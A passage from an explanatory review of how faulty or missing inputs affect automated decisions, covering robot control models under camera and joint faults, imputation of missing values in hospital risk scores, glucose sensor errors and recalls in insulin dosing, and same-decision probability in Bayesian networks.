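A camera can also be knocked out of place and keep working. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the simulated robot's set-up in 11 ways, each at five levels of severity, without changing the LIBERO tasks. It tested nine models over 881,500 episodes. The eight models tested on all four groups of tasks averaged 93.2% success with the normal set-up and 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five levels, from mildest to most severe. The table shows the middle level.

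| Change | Size | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera in a new place | 20° around the workspace, 1.2 times nearer or farther | 44.8 |
| Scene camera turned | 10° | 59.6 |
| Robot's base moved and turned | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2 |
| Direction of every command rotated | 10° | 75.2 |
| Different lens on the scene camera | field of view 8° wider or narrower | 77.7 |
| Different command rate | 50 per second instead of 20 | 78.6 |
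| Table higher or lower | 4 cm | 84.6 |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | 84.6 |
| Wrist camera turned and shifted | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0 |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 20% | 90.8 |
| Noise in the reported arm position | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1 |

The order depends on how large Cui and colleagues made each change. The wrist camera looks unimportant here only because a 4-degree turn is small. At the highest level, with a 15-degree turn and a 30 mm shift, π0.5 completed 8% to 32% of its tasks, depending on the group.

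A fault that slows the command rate can make the movements learned in training too large. At the normal 20 commands per second, the arm covers only a fraction of each requested movement before the next command arrives (about 17% in the one sequence that Cui and colleagues measured), and the models have learned to request larger movements than they need. At 5 commands per second, the arm has time to cover about 64% of the request, so it overshoots, and average success falls to 15.3%.

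Delay did even more harm in a pilot test, where 400 milliseconds of it reduced the success rate of the model OpenVLA-OFT from 97% to 1%. Cui and colleagues left delay out of the benchmark because ordinary software can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before getting new commands from the network. That works in LIBERO, where the objects stay still, but it would not help a robot that has to catch something.

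### Why altered images did not help

OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on LIBERO scenes with altered camera views, lighting and other features. Averaged over the five levels, it succeeded more often than OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera had turned (86.7% compared with 70.1%) or moved (78.7% compared with 59.0%). The extra training did not help with rotated commands, where OFT-Plus scored 66.3% and OpenVLA-OFT 67.3%. It also made practically no difference when the wrist camera's view was altered, because it had not included such views.

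Training on altered images teaches a network to give the same command for different images of the same scene. A calibration error that rotates the commands doesn't alter the images. The network gives the right command for each image, but the arm moves in the wrong direction. With a 10-degree rotation, a 10-centimetre movement ends about 1.7 centimetres to one side. Later images show the hand in the wrong place, which probably explains why the models still succeeded as often as they did. But to compensate properly, a network would have to compare its past commands with the movements that followed, and training on altered images gives it no practice at that.

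The form of the commands can matter more than this kind of training. X-VLA specifies where the hand should end up, while the other models specify how far it should move from where it is. X-VLA still succeeded 96.8% of the time when commands were rotated, since it can keep correcting towards a fixed target. When the scene camera moved, it succeeded 29.5% of the time, which was among the worst results. X-VLA's training data also differs from that of the other models, so the form of its commands may not be the only cause.

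### Noise in the commands

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 kinds of disturbance in *RobustVLA*, some applied directly to the commands and others to the images, instructions or surroundings. Without disturbance, their main test model, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), completed 96.0% of LIBERO tasks. Command noise of 2.5% of the possible range lowered this to 52.4%, and noise of 5% lowered it to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of these systems. They point out that the models learn from a fixed set of demonstrations, so one wrong movement can lead to a situation the demonstrations never covered, where further mistakes are more likely.

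The controllers' fragility is more certain than the ranking of the disturbances. Guo and colleagues expressed every disturbance as a percentage of its largest allowed value, but 2.5% of a pixel's brightness is not comparable to 2.5% of a movement.

The kind of command error matters at least as much as its size. On a scale where commands run from −1 to 1, π0 succeeded 31.4% of the time under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 23.0% of the time under a constant error of only 0.03. Random errors in successive commands partly cancel, while a constant error pushes the arm the same way every time. The models in LIBERO-RIG tolerated commands that were 20% too strong or too weak, possibly because commands become small near the target and a proportional error shrinks with them, while a constant error stays the same size.

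Guo and colleagues then trained π0 against the most harmful disturbances they could find. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels, but only from 23.0% to 42.3% with the constant command error. On a real arm, with 25 demonstrations of a task, average success under disturbance was 92.5% with this training and 37.5% without it. With 100 demonstrations, it was 95.0% with the training and 65.0% without it, so additional demonstrations gave some of the same protection.

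### Locked and stiff joints

A damaged joint differs from a noisy command because the command is correct but the arm can't carry it out. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked each of the seven joints of the simulated LIBERO arm in turn. The π0.5 model's average success rate fell from 96.6% to 48.4%, but the effect varied widely by joint. The model never succeeded with the second joint from the base locked, which mainly stops the arm from moving up and down, but it succeeded 86.9% of the time with the sixth joint locked.

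No controller could complete certain tasks with that joint locked, so some of these failures are weak evidence about the model. Jo and colleagues therefore also increased joint friction, which leaves every position reachable in principle. At 300 times normal friction, average success was 55.1%. They take this as evidence that the models fail even when the task remains possible. That may be true, but for six of the seven joints, success was within about seven percentage points of success with the joint locked. The friction may have nearly stopped those joints, which would make this test more similar to locking them than it appears.

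A fault can still reduce performance after it ends. When Jo and colleagues unlocked a joint partway through a task, the model completed fewer tasks the longer the joint had been locked, because by then the arm was far from any position it would normally reach.

Training π0.5 to handle noisy commands did not help when a joint locked. The version trained with Guo and colleagues' method averaged 47.5%, slightly below the ordinary version's 48.4%. A geometric correction did not help either, averaging 46.8% even though it was given the exact joint that had locked.

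Jo and colleagues got better results by adding a small network that infers from the arm's recent movements which joint is faulty and adjusts the commands for moving the hand. It raised average success to 55.2% with locked joints. With 300 times normal friction, a fault absent from its training, it raised success to 59.2%. On a real arm with one of two joints locked, π0.5 failed every trial without the added network and completed most trials with it. The network learns from fault-free runs of the same task, so each new task would first require such runs.

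### An input that matters only when another fails

The last row of the LIBERO-RIG table shows that noise in the reported arm position had no measurable effect, which seems to contradict the camera tests. But when Suh and colleagues trained versions of their models without that input, some results were much worse. The table compares success rates, in percent, with and without position data.

| Camera fault | π0.5 with | π0.5 without | GR00T with | GR00T without |
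|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 94.7 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Scene black | 23.3 | 12.7 | 44.7 | 32.7 |
| Wrist black | 21.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene frozen | 2.7 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first row is consistent with LIBERO-RIG. Position data adds almost nothing while both cameras work, because the images already show where the arm is, but it adds 8 to 21 percentage points when one camera goes black. The difference was larger on the real arm. When the scene image was black, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials with position data and in none without it.

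Suh and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding things from one camera while leaving them in place. When they hid most of the arm from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded 63.3% of the time with position data and 18.7% without it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded 2.7% of the time with or without the position data. Position data can replace a view of the arm, but it doesn't include the location of the bowl.

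For the same reason, position data is of little use when no camera works. In the kitchen tests of Jiang and colleagues, neither model finished any pick-and-place scene after losing all its cameras 30% of the way through. Position data therefore helps a good deal with one working camera, but adds almost nothing with two, or with none when the task is picking things up. It also seems to lose most of its value when an image freezes, perhaps because the network relies on the outdated picture. With a frozen wrist image, π0.5 moved other objects slightly more often with position data (42.7% of episodes) than without it (37.3%).

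Some of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the models. Two of the nine models in LIBERO-RIG scored the same with and without the noise because they never read the arm's position. π0.5 may not read it either. Cui and colleagues list the released LIBERO version as reading the position, but Suh and colleagues state that it does not. OpenVLA-OFT does read the position, yet its success rate fell only from 96.6% to 94.7% at the highest noise level, 5 centimetres and 8 degrees. X-VLA, which uses the reported position to set its targets, fell from 97.6% to 77.7%.

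Cui and colleagues added noise to the position data given to a trained model, while Suh and colleagues trained separate models without position data. Neither study combined noisy position data with a failed camera, the case in which the noise should do the most harm. An engineer who tests one fault at a time could easily conclude that the position data needs no protection.

Noise in the position reading was harmless only when it affected just the copy that the network receives. When Cui and colleagues added noise of 2 centimetres to the motor controller's own measurement instead, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one group of tasks was 47.0%, compared with 96.0% when only the network's copy was noisy. A faulty joint sensor on a real robot would probably corrupt both readings.

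## What happens to a medical decision when readings are missing or wrong?

Missing values are common in hospital data, whereas a robot controller normally receives every input at every step. In the intensive-care records that Siddappa and colleagues used, 71.9% of the input values for their sepsis model were missing. The median time between laboratory measurements was five hours, and the longest was 326 hours. A model that produces a score every hour therefore works mostly with old or estimated values, and the estimation method can determine who gets an alert.

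### Why values are missing

Statisticians sort missing values into three categories by what the chance of a gap depends on, and *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) uses these categories. A value is "missing completely at random" if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a technician drops a tube of blood. It is "missing at random" if the chance depends only on data in the record. For example, a clinic that records everyone's age might give memory tests mainly to people over 65. A value is "missing not at random" if the chance depends on something the record lacks, such as the unmeasured value itself. For example, lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen. A doctor may test a patient's lactate because the patient looks grey, which the record doesn't show, and the doctor expects a high result.

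Test results can be missing at random when a model is developed but missing not at random when it is used. This can happen if patients who later deteriorate get more tests. Researchers working with old records know who deteriorated and can account for it, but clinicians at the bedside don't know yet.

The absence of a test result can therefore be informative about a patient's risk. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied 6,039 admissions to general wards in a South Korean hospital. In 217 of them the patient deteriorated, meaning that they died, had a cardiac arrest or needed an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Lactate results were missing for 83% of the stable patients but only 7% of those who deteriorated. Of the patients with a lactate result, 17% deteriorated (201 of 1,173), compared with 0.3% of those without one (16 of 4,866). Some of this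 contrast comes from the mix of wards, since about 64% of the admissions were to obstetrics and gynaecology, where deterioration was rare and lactate tests presumably were too.

Sim and colleagues also trained two experimental models. The first used five vital signs and age, and the second used the same inputs plus a yes-or-no entry for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests. The second model never received the test results, but its AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.831 for the first. Siddappa and colleagues cite an earlier study that predicted death within 30 days from a list of missing measurements alone, with an AUROC of 0.68.

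Whether a patient has a test result reflects the judgement of doctors and nurses, so what it indicates about the patient changes when their testing habits change. If a hospital starts to measure lactate in everyone on admission, a lactate result no longer means that somebody was worried. A fault can also make it look as if nobody ordered a test. If the connection between the laboratory and the records system breaks, a very ill patient's results will be missing, and a model that has learned to associate missing tests with stable patients may give that patient a lower risk score.

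### Ways to fill a gap

Suppose a patient's lactate was 4.0 millimoles per litre six hours ago, well above the normal range of 0.6 to 2.3, and nobody has measured it since. The table shows what a model might receive. The mean is close to the one at Sim and colleagues' hospital, but the regression and multiple-imputation values are invented.

| Method | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
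| Last value carried forward | 4.0 | may be out of date |
| Mean of recorded values | 1.6 | ignores everything known about this patient |
| Normal value | 1.0 | makes a lost result look reassuring |
| Regression imputation | 2.4, predicted from the patient's other readings | presents a guess as a measurement |
| Multiple imputation | 1.7, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.3, random draws around the prediction | hard to use at the bedside |
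| Missingness indicator | a filled-in value, plus a 1 to mark it as missing | misleads if testing habits change |

Many systems combine several ways of handling missing readings. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, predict deaths in intensive care from 17 measurements and the clinicians' notes. When a measurement is missing, their software carries the last value forward if there is one and otherwise uses a normal value, such as a heart rate of 86. It also records whether each value was measured, so the model can distinguish a measured 86 from an assumed one. If all the notes or all the measurements are missing, the system relies on the other source alone. But the researchers excluded patients without notes, so they could only test the fallback for missing notes by removing notes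 from patients who had them, and those patients may differ from patients who really have none.

Developers can also leave out an input that is missing too often. *MIASurviveMTP* (Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues, 2025), which predicts survival after massive blood transfusion, excludes every variable that was missing for more than half of the patients. It fills the remaining gaps with the median or the most common value.

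Some models don't need missing values to be filled in. A decision tree can learn which branch to take when a value is absent. Developers can also fit a separate model, called a pattern sub-model, for each combination of available inputs. Two inputs require four such models, but 39 inputs would in principle require about 550 billion, and most combinations would have few patients or none.

### Using the same method in development and at the bedside

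A model's developers and the hospital that installs it often handle missing readings differently. Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated the effects of this difference in 600 scenarios. Each scenario used 100,000 patients to develop the model and another 100,000 to test the finished model (validation). The model had two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and X₁ was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients.

One of their settings shows how a mismatch causes harm. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.75. The true score, apart from a constant, is

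0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂

on the log-odds scale, where adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of the outcome. If a patient's X₁ is missing at random, the best estimate of it is 0.75 X₂, which gives a score of 0.875 X₂. Filling the gap with the mean, 0, gives only 0.5 X₂. For a patient with X₂ = 2, the scores are 1.75 and 1.0, so mean filling cuts the estimated odds by more than half. A model developed with mean filling would have learned to put more weight on X₂ to compensate. A model developed on complete data has not.

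In the simulations, when the deployed model replaced missing values with the mean, developing it with any other method made its predicted risks less accurate, whatever the reason the values were missing. Validating it with any other method gave a biased estimate of its performance. Tsvetanova and colleagues conclude that if a deployed model has to accept missing values, its developers should use the same method to fill them in during development, validation and deployment.

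Multiple imputation, a standard method in medical research, works properly only if the outcome is used to help predict the missing values. Otherwise the randomly drawn values are too weakly related to the outcome, and the model underestimates how much the input matters. At the bedside, the outcome is what the model predicts, so it cannot help to fill the gaps. The simulations therefore support multiple imputation with the outcome for developing a model that will always have complete data in use. Even then, the method failed when the chance that a value was missing depended on both the value itself and the outcome. Real models have many more inputs and far fewer patients than the simulations, so the size of these effects in practice is uncertain.

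### A hospital warning score with different fillings

The main experiment by Sim and colleagues probably shows the negative effect of such a mismatch, although they interpret it differently. It tested VC-MAES, a neural network that predicts deterioration up to six hours ahead. When a reading is missing, VC-MAES uses the last recorded value, or assumes a normal value if there is none.

| What VC-MAES received | AUROC |
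|---|---|
| Vital signs and age only, with normal values for the rest | 0.896 |
| All recorded data, with gaps filled in the usual way | 0.918 |
| All recorded data, with gaps filled by random values near the mean | 0.883 |
| All recorded data, with gaps filled by multiple imputation | 0.827 |

Removing every laboratory result lowered the AUROC of VC-MAES by only 0.022. With vital signs alone, it still did better than the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system with an AUROC of 0.797. Filling the gaps with plausible estimates gave worse results than leaving out all the laboratory results.

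The errors were mostly in the scores of stable patients, who had the most missing readings. When the gaps were filled with random values near the mean, these patients' average score on a scale of 0 to 100 rose from 7.7 to 10.6, while the average for patients who deteriorated barely changed (52.6 and 52.8). At a threshold that catches 80% of deteriorations, the false-alarm rate rose from 14.5% to 21.7%.

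Sim and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of information about which tests doctors chose to order. That is plausible, but VC-MAES was trained with normal values in place of missing tests, and the researchers apparently changed how missing values were filled without retraining it. The network may therefore have done worse because it received values it had not learned to interpret as missing tests. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to retrain the network with each method.

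The researchers drew the random values from within one standard deviation of the mean, separately for patients who did and did not deteriorate. No hospital could do this, because it would need to know in advance who will deteriorate. This knowledge should, if anything, have made prediction easier, so the decline is surprising. But the result is a poor guide to how well simply replacing missing readings with the mean would work.

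Six of the 13 authors work at AITRICS, which makes VC-MAES, and the results favour the way VC-MAES fills gaps. The data come from one hospital. Using only vital signs and age, the experimental model scored 0.831 and VC-MAES scored 0.896, so knowing which tests doctors ordered might add less to a stronger model.

### Ten alerts in a 100-bed unit

The alert lists that Siddappa and colleagues compared in October 2026 show which patients would gain or lose an alert, which the VC-MAES results do not. They tested nine methods of filling in missing values and one classifier that accepts gaps. They trained each version on 28,235 patients and tested it on the other 12,101. Each version ranked the test patients by their highest hourly risk and flagged the top tenth, or 1,211 patients.

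Eight of the ten versions had an hourly AUROC between 0.722 and 0.733. The classifier that accepts missing readings scored 0.744, and the version that carries the last value forward scored 0.787. The overlap between two versions' alert lists (the Jaccard index, or patients on both lists divided by patients on either) ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 among the eight similar versions, but only from 0.40 to 0.45 between the last-value version and any other. The last-value version was also more accurate, so its low overlap is not an example of equally accurate versions flagging different patients.

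If two lists of n patients share s of them, the Jaccard index is

J = s / (2n − s), so s = 2nJ / (1 + J).

In a 100-bed unit that gives alerts for ten patients, J = 0.43 means that the two lists share six patients. Switching methods would replace the other four with four others, without changing the number of alerts. Two of the neural-network methods ranked all the patients almost identically (rank correlation 0.975), but the overlap between their lists was only 0.75, because a small change in rank can move a patient across the cut-off.

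Shorter lists overlap less. When each version flagged only 5% of patients, the lowest overlap between two lists was 0.305, so more than half the patients on each list were not on the other.

By a rough calculation from the study's figures, if a hospital switched from MIDA, a neural-network method, to the last-value method, about 490 of the 1,211 flagged patients would lose their alerts, 74 of them with sepsis. About 490 other patients would gain alerts, 111 of them with sepsis. Siddappa and colleagues conclude that such a switch mostly exchanges one set of false alarms for another, and the numbers support this, since most patients in both groups do not have sepsis. But although there would be 37 more correct alerts overall, 74 patients with sepsis would no longer be flagged.

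The extra alerts may also be less useful than their number suggests. Of the 111 patients with sepsis whom only the last-value method flagged, 63 had an alert before the first hour labelled as sepsis, with a median lead of five hours. Patients whom both methods flagged had leads of 22 to 26 hours. Doctors tend to test when they are worried, so carrying an abnormal result forward may preserve a real warning, but it may also keep an old result in use after the patient has recovered. The study cannot show which happened.

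The study is also limited to data from two American hospital systems and to one type of classifier, which all ten versions used. Three of the filling methods normally use a patient's whole history, but here they filled each hour separately, which removed their main advantage. The researchers deliberately left out missingness indicators, which might have brought the lists closer together, and did not test whether different alerts would change treatment. The overlap also doesn't show which list is better or how likely a missing value is to change a particular patient's decision, though analysts can calculate that probability exactly for some models. Still, comparing the old and new lists before changing a filling method takes little effort and finds changes that AUROC misses.

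### Models that learn to avoid gaps

If the filling method can change who gets an alert, it may be safer to use a model that seldom needs a filled-in value. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, train models to do this. They define missingness reliance, ρ, as the share of people for whom the model needs at least one missing value. Training then minimises

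average prediction error + α × ρ

where a larger α makes the model avoid gaps more strongly.

One example is a decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree starts with the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, as measured by an MRI scan. This is informative, but 77% of the patients had no scan, so the tree's reliance on missing values is 77%. Its AUROC is 0.74. The alternative tree starts with a memory test and uses the scan only for patients who did badly on the test, all of whom had a scan. Its reliance is zero, and its AUROC is 0.73.

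When the training program chooses each question in the tree, it adds a penalty for patients who reach that question without the input it needs. The tree can then use an input for some patients and avoid it for others. A linear model can't do this because it uses the same inputs for every patient. Its penalty on the weight of input j is λ + αm_j, where m_j is the share of patients missing that input. With λ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 for an input that is always present and 0.087 for one that is missing 77% of the time. Training drops the second input unless it improves predictions enough to justify the penalty.

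Models designed to avoid relying on missing values often lost little accuracy. In data on 1,337 people with suspected dementia, a standard ensemble of trees had an AUROC of 0.790 and relied on a missing value for 60.9% of people. The gap-avoiding ensemble had an AUROC of 0.785 and relied on one for 1.6%. In a US health survey, ordinary logistic regression relied on a missing value for every person, while the gap-avoiding version did so for 0.4%, and AUROC fell only from 0.851 to 0.845. Stempfle and colleagues accepted some loss by choosing the versions that relied least on missing values among those that kept at least 95% of the best AUROC. They did not count how many individual decisions changed.

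The method works only if the missing values follow a pattern. If a fifth of scans are missing by chance and the model uses the scan for everyone, it will rely on a missing value for at least 20% of patients, however it was trained. When the absence of a test is informative, a model with missingness indicators may do better. Faults can also disrupt the pattern the tree depends on, which is that everyone with a poor memory score in the training data had a scan. If the scanner breaks down, the tree has to use a missing value for exactly the patients it rates most at risk.

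### How a wrong glucose reading changes a dose

Unlike a missing value, a wrong but plausible one gives software no warning, and in automated insulin delivery it can lead directly to the wrong treatment. For people with type 1 diabetes, who make no insulin of their own, a sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. The insulin changes the patient's glucose, which changes the next reading. Some algorithms are conventional control rules and others are neural networks, but both depend on the same sensor.

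A simple rule for a correction dose is

dose = (reading − target) / sensitivity

where sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Suppose the target is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the sensitivity is 50 and the true glucose is 210. The table shows the effect of an error of 60 in either direction, ignoring food and earlier doses.

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Dose (units) | True glucose afterwards (mg/dL) |
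|---|---|---|
| 210, correct | 2.0 | 110 |
| 150, too low | 0.8 | 170 |
| 270, too high | 3.2 | 50 |

A falsely low reading leads to too little insulin, which leaves the patient with too much glucose. If the reading is falsely high, the patient gets too much insulin, and in this case glucose falls well below 70 mg/dL, the usual limit for low blood sugar. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* describes the same two dangers. The overdose is usually more urgent because severe low blood sugar can quickly cause seizures or loss of consciousness, but a long period with too little insulin can also be fatal.

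Automated dosing does not correct a constant error. If the sensor always reads too high, the algorithm brings the reading to the target, and the true glucose settles below the target by the same amount as the error. With a target of 110 mg/dL and an error of +60, the true glucose is again 50. Random errors partly cancel over successive readings, as they did in the robot arm's commands.

A safeguard can fail at the same time as the system it protects if both use the same sensor. Some experimental systems also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. In a trial described in the review, falsely high readings delayed the glucagon and made it less effective at preventing low blood sugar.

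### Recalled sensors

In November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors could give falsely low readings because of a problem on one production line (Abbott, 2025). The announcement covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of them already used or expired. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States.

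The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an early alert in December and placed the recall in its most serious class in February 2026. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, reported serious injuries had risen to 860 by 7 January 2026, while reported deaths remained at seven. The notice explains that people who trust a falsely low reading may eat too much carbohydrate or skip or delay insulin.

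People mostly make these decisions themselves. The sensors can also send readings to connected devices, but neither notice states how many of the injured people used automated dosing. The reports link the injuries and deaths to the faulty sensors but do not prove that the sensors caused them.

The opposite fault led to a smaller recall in 2024. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* covers three lots of Libre 3 sensors, some of which could read falsely high. It lists two injuries and no deaths. This recall probably involved far fewer sensors, so the lower number of injuries and deaths does not mean that high readings are safer.

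A glucose sensor can read falsely low when someone lies on it, even if it has no manufacturing defect. Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, followed a 10-year-old boy with a Libre 3 sensor and an automated insulin pump for 14 days. When pressure on the sensor produced falsely low readings, the system reduced or stopped his insulin. His glucose often rose too high afterwards, and his carers gave 18 manual correction doses over the two weeks. The pump resumed delivery once the readings returned to normal, so its insulin could add to the manual doses. The carers therefore watched him for another 90 to 120 minutes in case his glucose fell too low. They had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights.

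This is a single case with no comparable record from before the boy had the automated system, and his blood sugar control had improved overall. But it shows how a brief false low reading can lead to real high blood sugar, and how treating that high can then risk a real low. A test that covered only the first wrong dose would miss these later effects.

### Injecting faults into simulated patients

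Researchers cannot give real patients wrong doses to see what happens, so they use simulated ones. Zhou, Ren and Kouzel (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, connected two dosing algorithms to two simulators of glucose in the body. In one simulator, glucose G changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(c + I) × G + P + M

where c is the body's use of glucose without extra insulin, I is the current effect of insulin, P is the glucose that the liver produces and M is the glucose from meals. Insulin has to pass from the skin into the blood and then take effect, with a delay at each stage. An overdose therefore continues to lower glucose after the sensor has recovered, and the algorithm can stop the pump but cannot take insulin back.

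*KnowSafe* (2023) describes a typical set of faults, in which the software repeats an old glucose reading, adds or subtracts 32 or 64 mg/dL, or replaces the reading with 175 or 80. All the altered values stay within the acceptable range, so a check for impossible readings would miss them. A constant error of +64 with a target of 110 would eventually bring the patient's glucose down to 46, by the calculation above. A false reading of 80 could make the algorithm withhold insulin from someone whose glucose is dangerously high.

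Timing also matters, because the same error does more harm when glucose is already falling. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) therefore varies when each fault starts and how long it lasts. It injects 882 faults for each simulated patient and uses the resulting 2.6 million data points to train and test software that predicts hazards.

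To choose realistic faults, Zhou and colleagues searched FDA records from 2012 to 2021. They found 48 recalls and 1.62 million adverse-event reports for glucose monitors, and 44 recalls and 1.11 million reports for insulin pumps. They caution that the number of reports alone cannot establish what caused the events. Pump faults remain a problem. *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) links the November 2026 recall of that pump to 1,248 serious injuries.

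Simulated patients may also be easier to treat than real ones. In Zhou and colleagues' closed-loop simulations, the two algorithms kept glucose in the safe range 93% and 79% of the time, while patients in the clinical trial that the researchers used for comparison were in that range 66% of the time. The algorithms may be better than the trial's treatment, but real patients also exercise, misjudge meals and sleep on their sensors. A controller that withstands a fault in simulation may therefore have less margin for error in a real patient.

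## Can the effect of a missing or unreliable input on one decision be calculated exactly?

An analyst can calculate exactly how likely a missing test result is to change one patient's alert, given a probability model of how the inputs relate to the disease and to each other. Most work on this question uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables linked by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The calculation is quick for two tests but can become very slow for a few dozen.

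### One missing test

Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease. Test A is positive for 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, 180 have the disease and test positive, and 80 test positive without having it. A patient who tests positive has the disease with probability 180/260, or 0.69. If the alert threshold is a probability of 0.5, this patient's result triggers an alert.

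The result of test B is missing. Test B is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, and its errors are independent of test A's.

| Result of test B | Probability of this result | Probability of disease | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.62 | 0.90 | yes |
| Negative | 0.38 | 0.36 | no |

The alert would stand with probability 0.62. This is the same-decision probability (SDP), the probability that a threshold decision would stay the same if the unobserved inputs became known. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, trace the idea to a 2010 paper by Darwiche and Choi. They use the formal definition that Choi, Xue and Darwiche gave in 2012:

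SDP = Σ_h [P(d | k, h) ≥ T] × P(h | k)

Here d is the disease, k the known inputs, T the threshold and h one possible set of values for the missing inputs. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the probabilities of every set of values that would leave the alert in place. For a decision not to alert, the condition becomes P(d | k, h) < T.

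Suppose the missing test is weaker, and positive for 60% of patients with the disease and 40% of those without it. A positive result would move the probability of disease to 0.77, and a negative result would move it to 0.60. Both are above 0.5, so the SDP is 1 and there is no need to wait for the result before sending the alert. An SDP of 1 means only that the missing result would not change the decision. The alert could still be wrong, since the patient has a 31% chance of being healthy.

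Missing inputs can change a decision together even if none of them could change it alone. When three independent tests of the weaker kind are missing, negative results on all three would lower the probability of disease to 0.40 and stop the alert, but one or two negative results would not. The SDP with all three missing is 0.89. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (Kwisthout, 2022) gives an example with only two unknown variables. Learning either one alone raises the probability of a conclusion to at most 0.44, but learning both can raise it to 0.60.

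### Why distance from the threshold can mislead

A decision whose probability is closer to the threshold can be less likely to change when missing readings arrive. Chen and colleagues show this with two versions of a network that detects intruders. In both, the threshold is 0.5 and two of the four sensors have not reported. In the first version, the probability of an intruder is 0.775 and the same-decision probability (SDP), the chance that the missing readings would leave the decision unchanged, is 0.781. In the second, the probability of an intruder is only 0.599 but the SDP is 1, because no reading from the missing sensors could reverse the decision.

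The reason is easier to see using odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. The clinic's patients start with odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A positive test A is nine times as likely with the disease as without it, so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 2.25. The alert is raised when the odds are at least 1. Test B would multiply or divide the odds by 4, and dividing them would bring them below 1 and reverse the alert. The weaker test would multiply or divide them by only 1.5, which would leave them above 1. Whether a missing test could change the decision therefore depends on its strength as well as the distance from the threshold.

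A small change in the threshold can also make the SDP jump. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) examines how the two are related. With test B missing, the alert has an SDP of 1 at any threshold up to 0.36, and 0.62 from there up to 0.69. At a threshold of 0.70 there is no alert, and the decision not to alert has an SDP of only 0.38, so the missing test result would more likely than not reverse it.

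### A reading that may be wrong

The same model can handle an unreliable input. Suppose a fault inverts the reading of test A with probability e, whether or not the patient is ill. A positive reading then has probability 0.9 − 0.8e for a patient with the disease and 0.1 + 0.8e for one without it. After a positive reading, with no result from test B, the probability of disease is

(0.18 − 0.16e) / (0.26 + 0.48e)

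This is 0.69 when e is 0, 0.61 when e is 0.05, and exactly 0.5 when e is 0.125. If faults are any more frequent, a positive reading no longer justifies an alert. Software that still uses the original figures will keep calculating 0.69, and the alert will keep firing.

Another way is to treat the sensor's condition as a missing input. If e is 0.05, the chance that this positive reading is inverted is 13% rather than 5%, because most patients are healthy and inversion turns many correct negatives into false positives. If a technician discovered that the reading was inverted, the probability of disease would fall to 0.03 and the alert would stop. The SDP is therefore 0.87.

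Chen and colleagues calculate an example with two sensors, each of which may be working, stuck on "positive" or reporting the opposite of the truth. Both read positive, which gives a probability of 0.88, above the threshold of 0.6. Only four of the nine combinations of sensor conditions would leave the decision unchanged, but the SDP is 0.975 because those four include by far the most likely case, in which both sensors work.

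### When the model's own numbers are wrong

These results are exact only if the model is right. Sensitivity analysis shows how far a probability in the model can change before the decision changes. If test B is missing and test A's reading is reliable, the alert stands as long as at least 10% of patients have the disease. With the other probabilities unchanged, it also stands if test A detects at least 40% of cases, or if its false-positive rate is no more than 22.5%.

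Limits calculated for one number at a time can overstate how much error a decision can tolerate. A fault that inverts 12.5% of readings lowers the detection rate to 80% and raises the false-positive rate to 20%. Each rate is within its own limit, but together they bring the probability of disease down to the threshold. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020), checking all the numbers at once is intractable for Bayesian networks in general, though there is an efficient method for networks shaped like binary trees.

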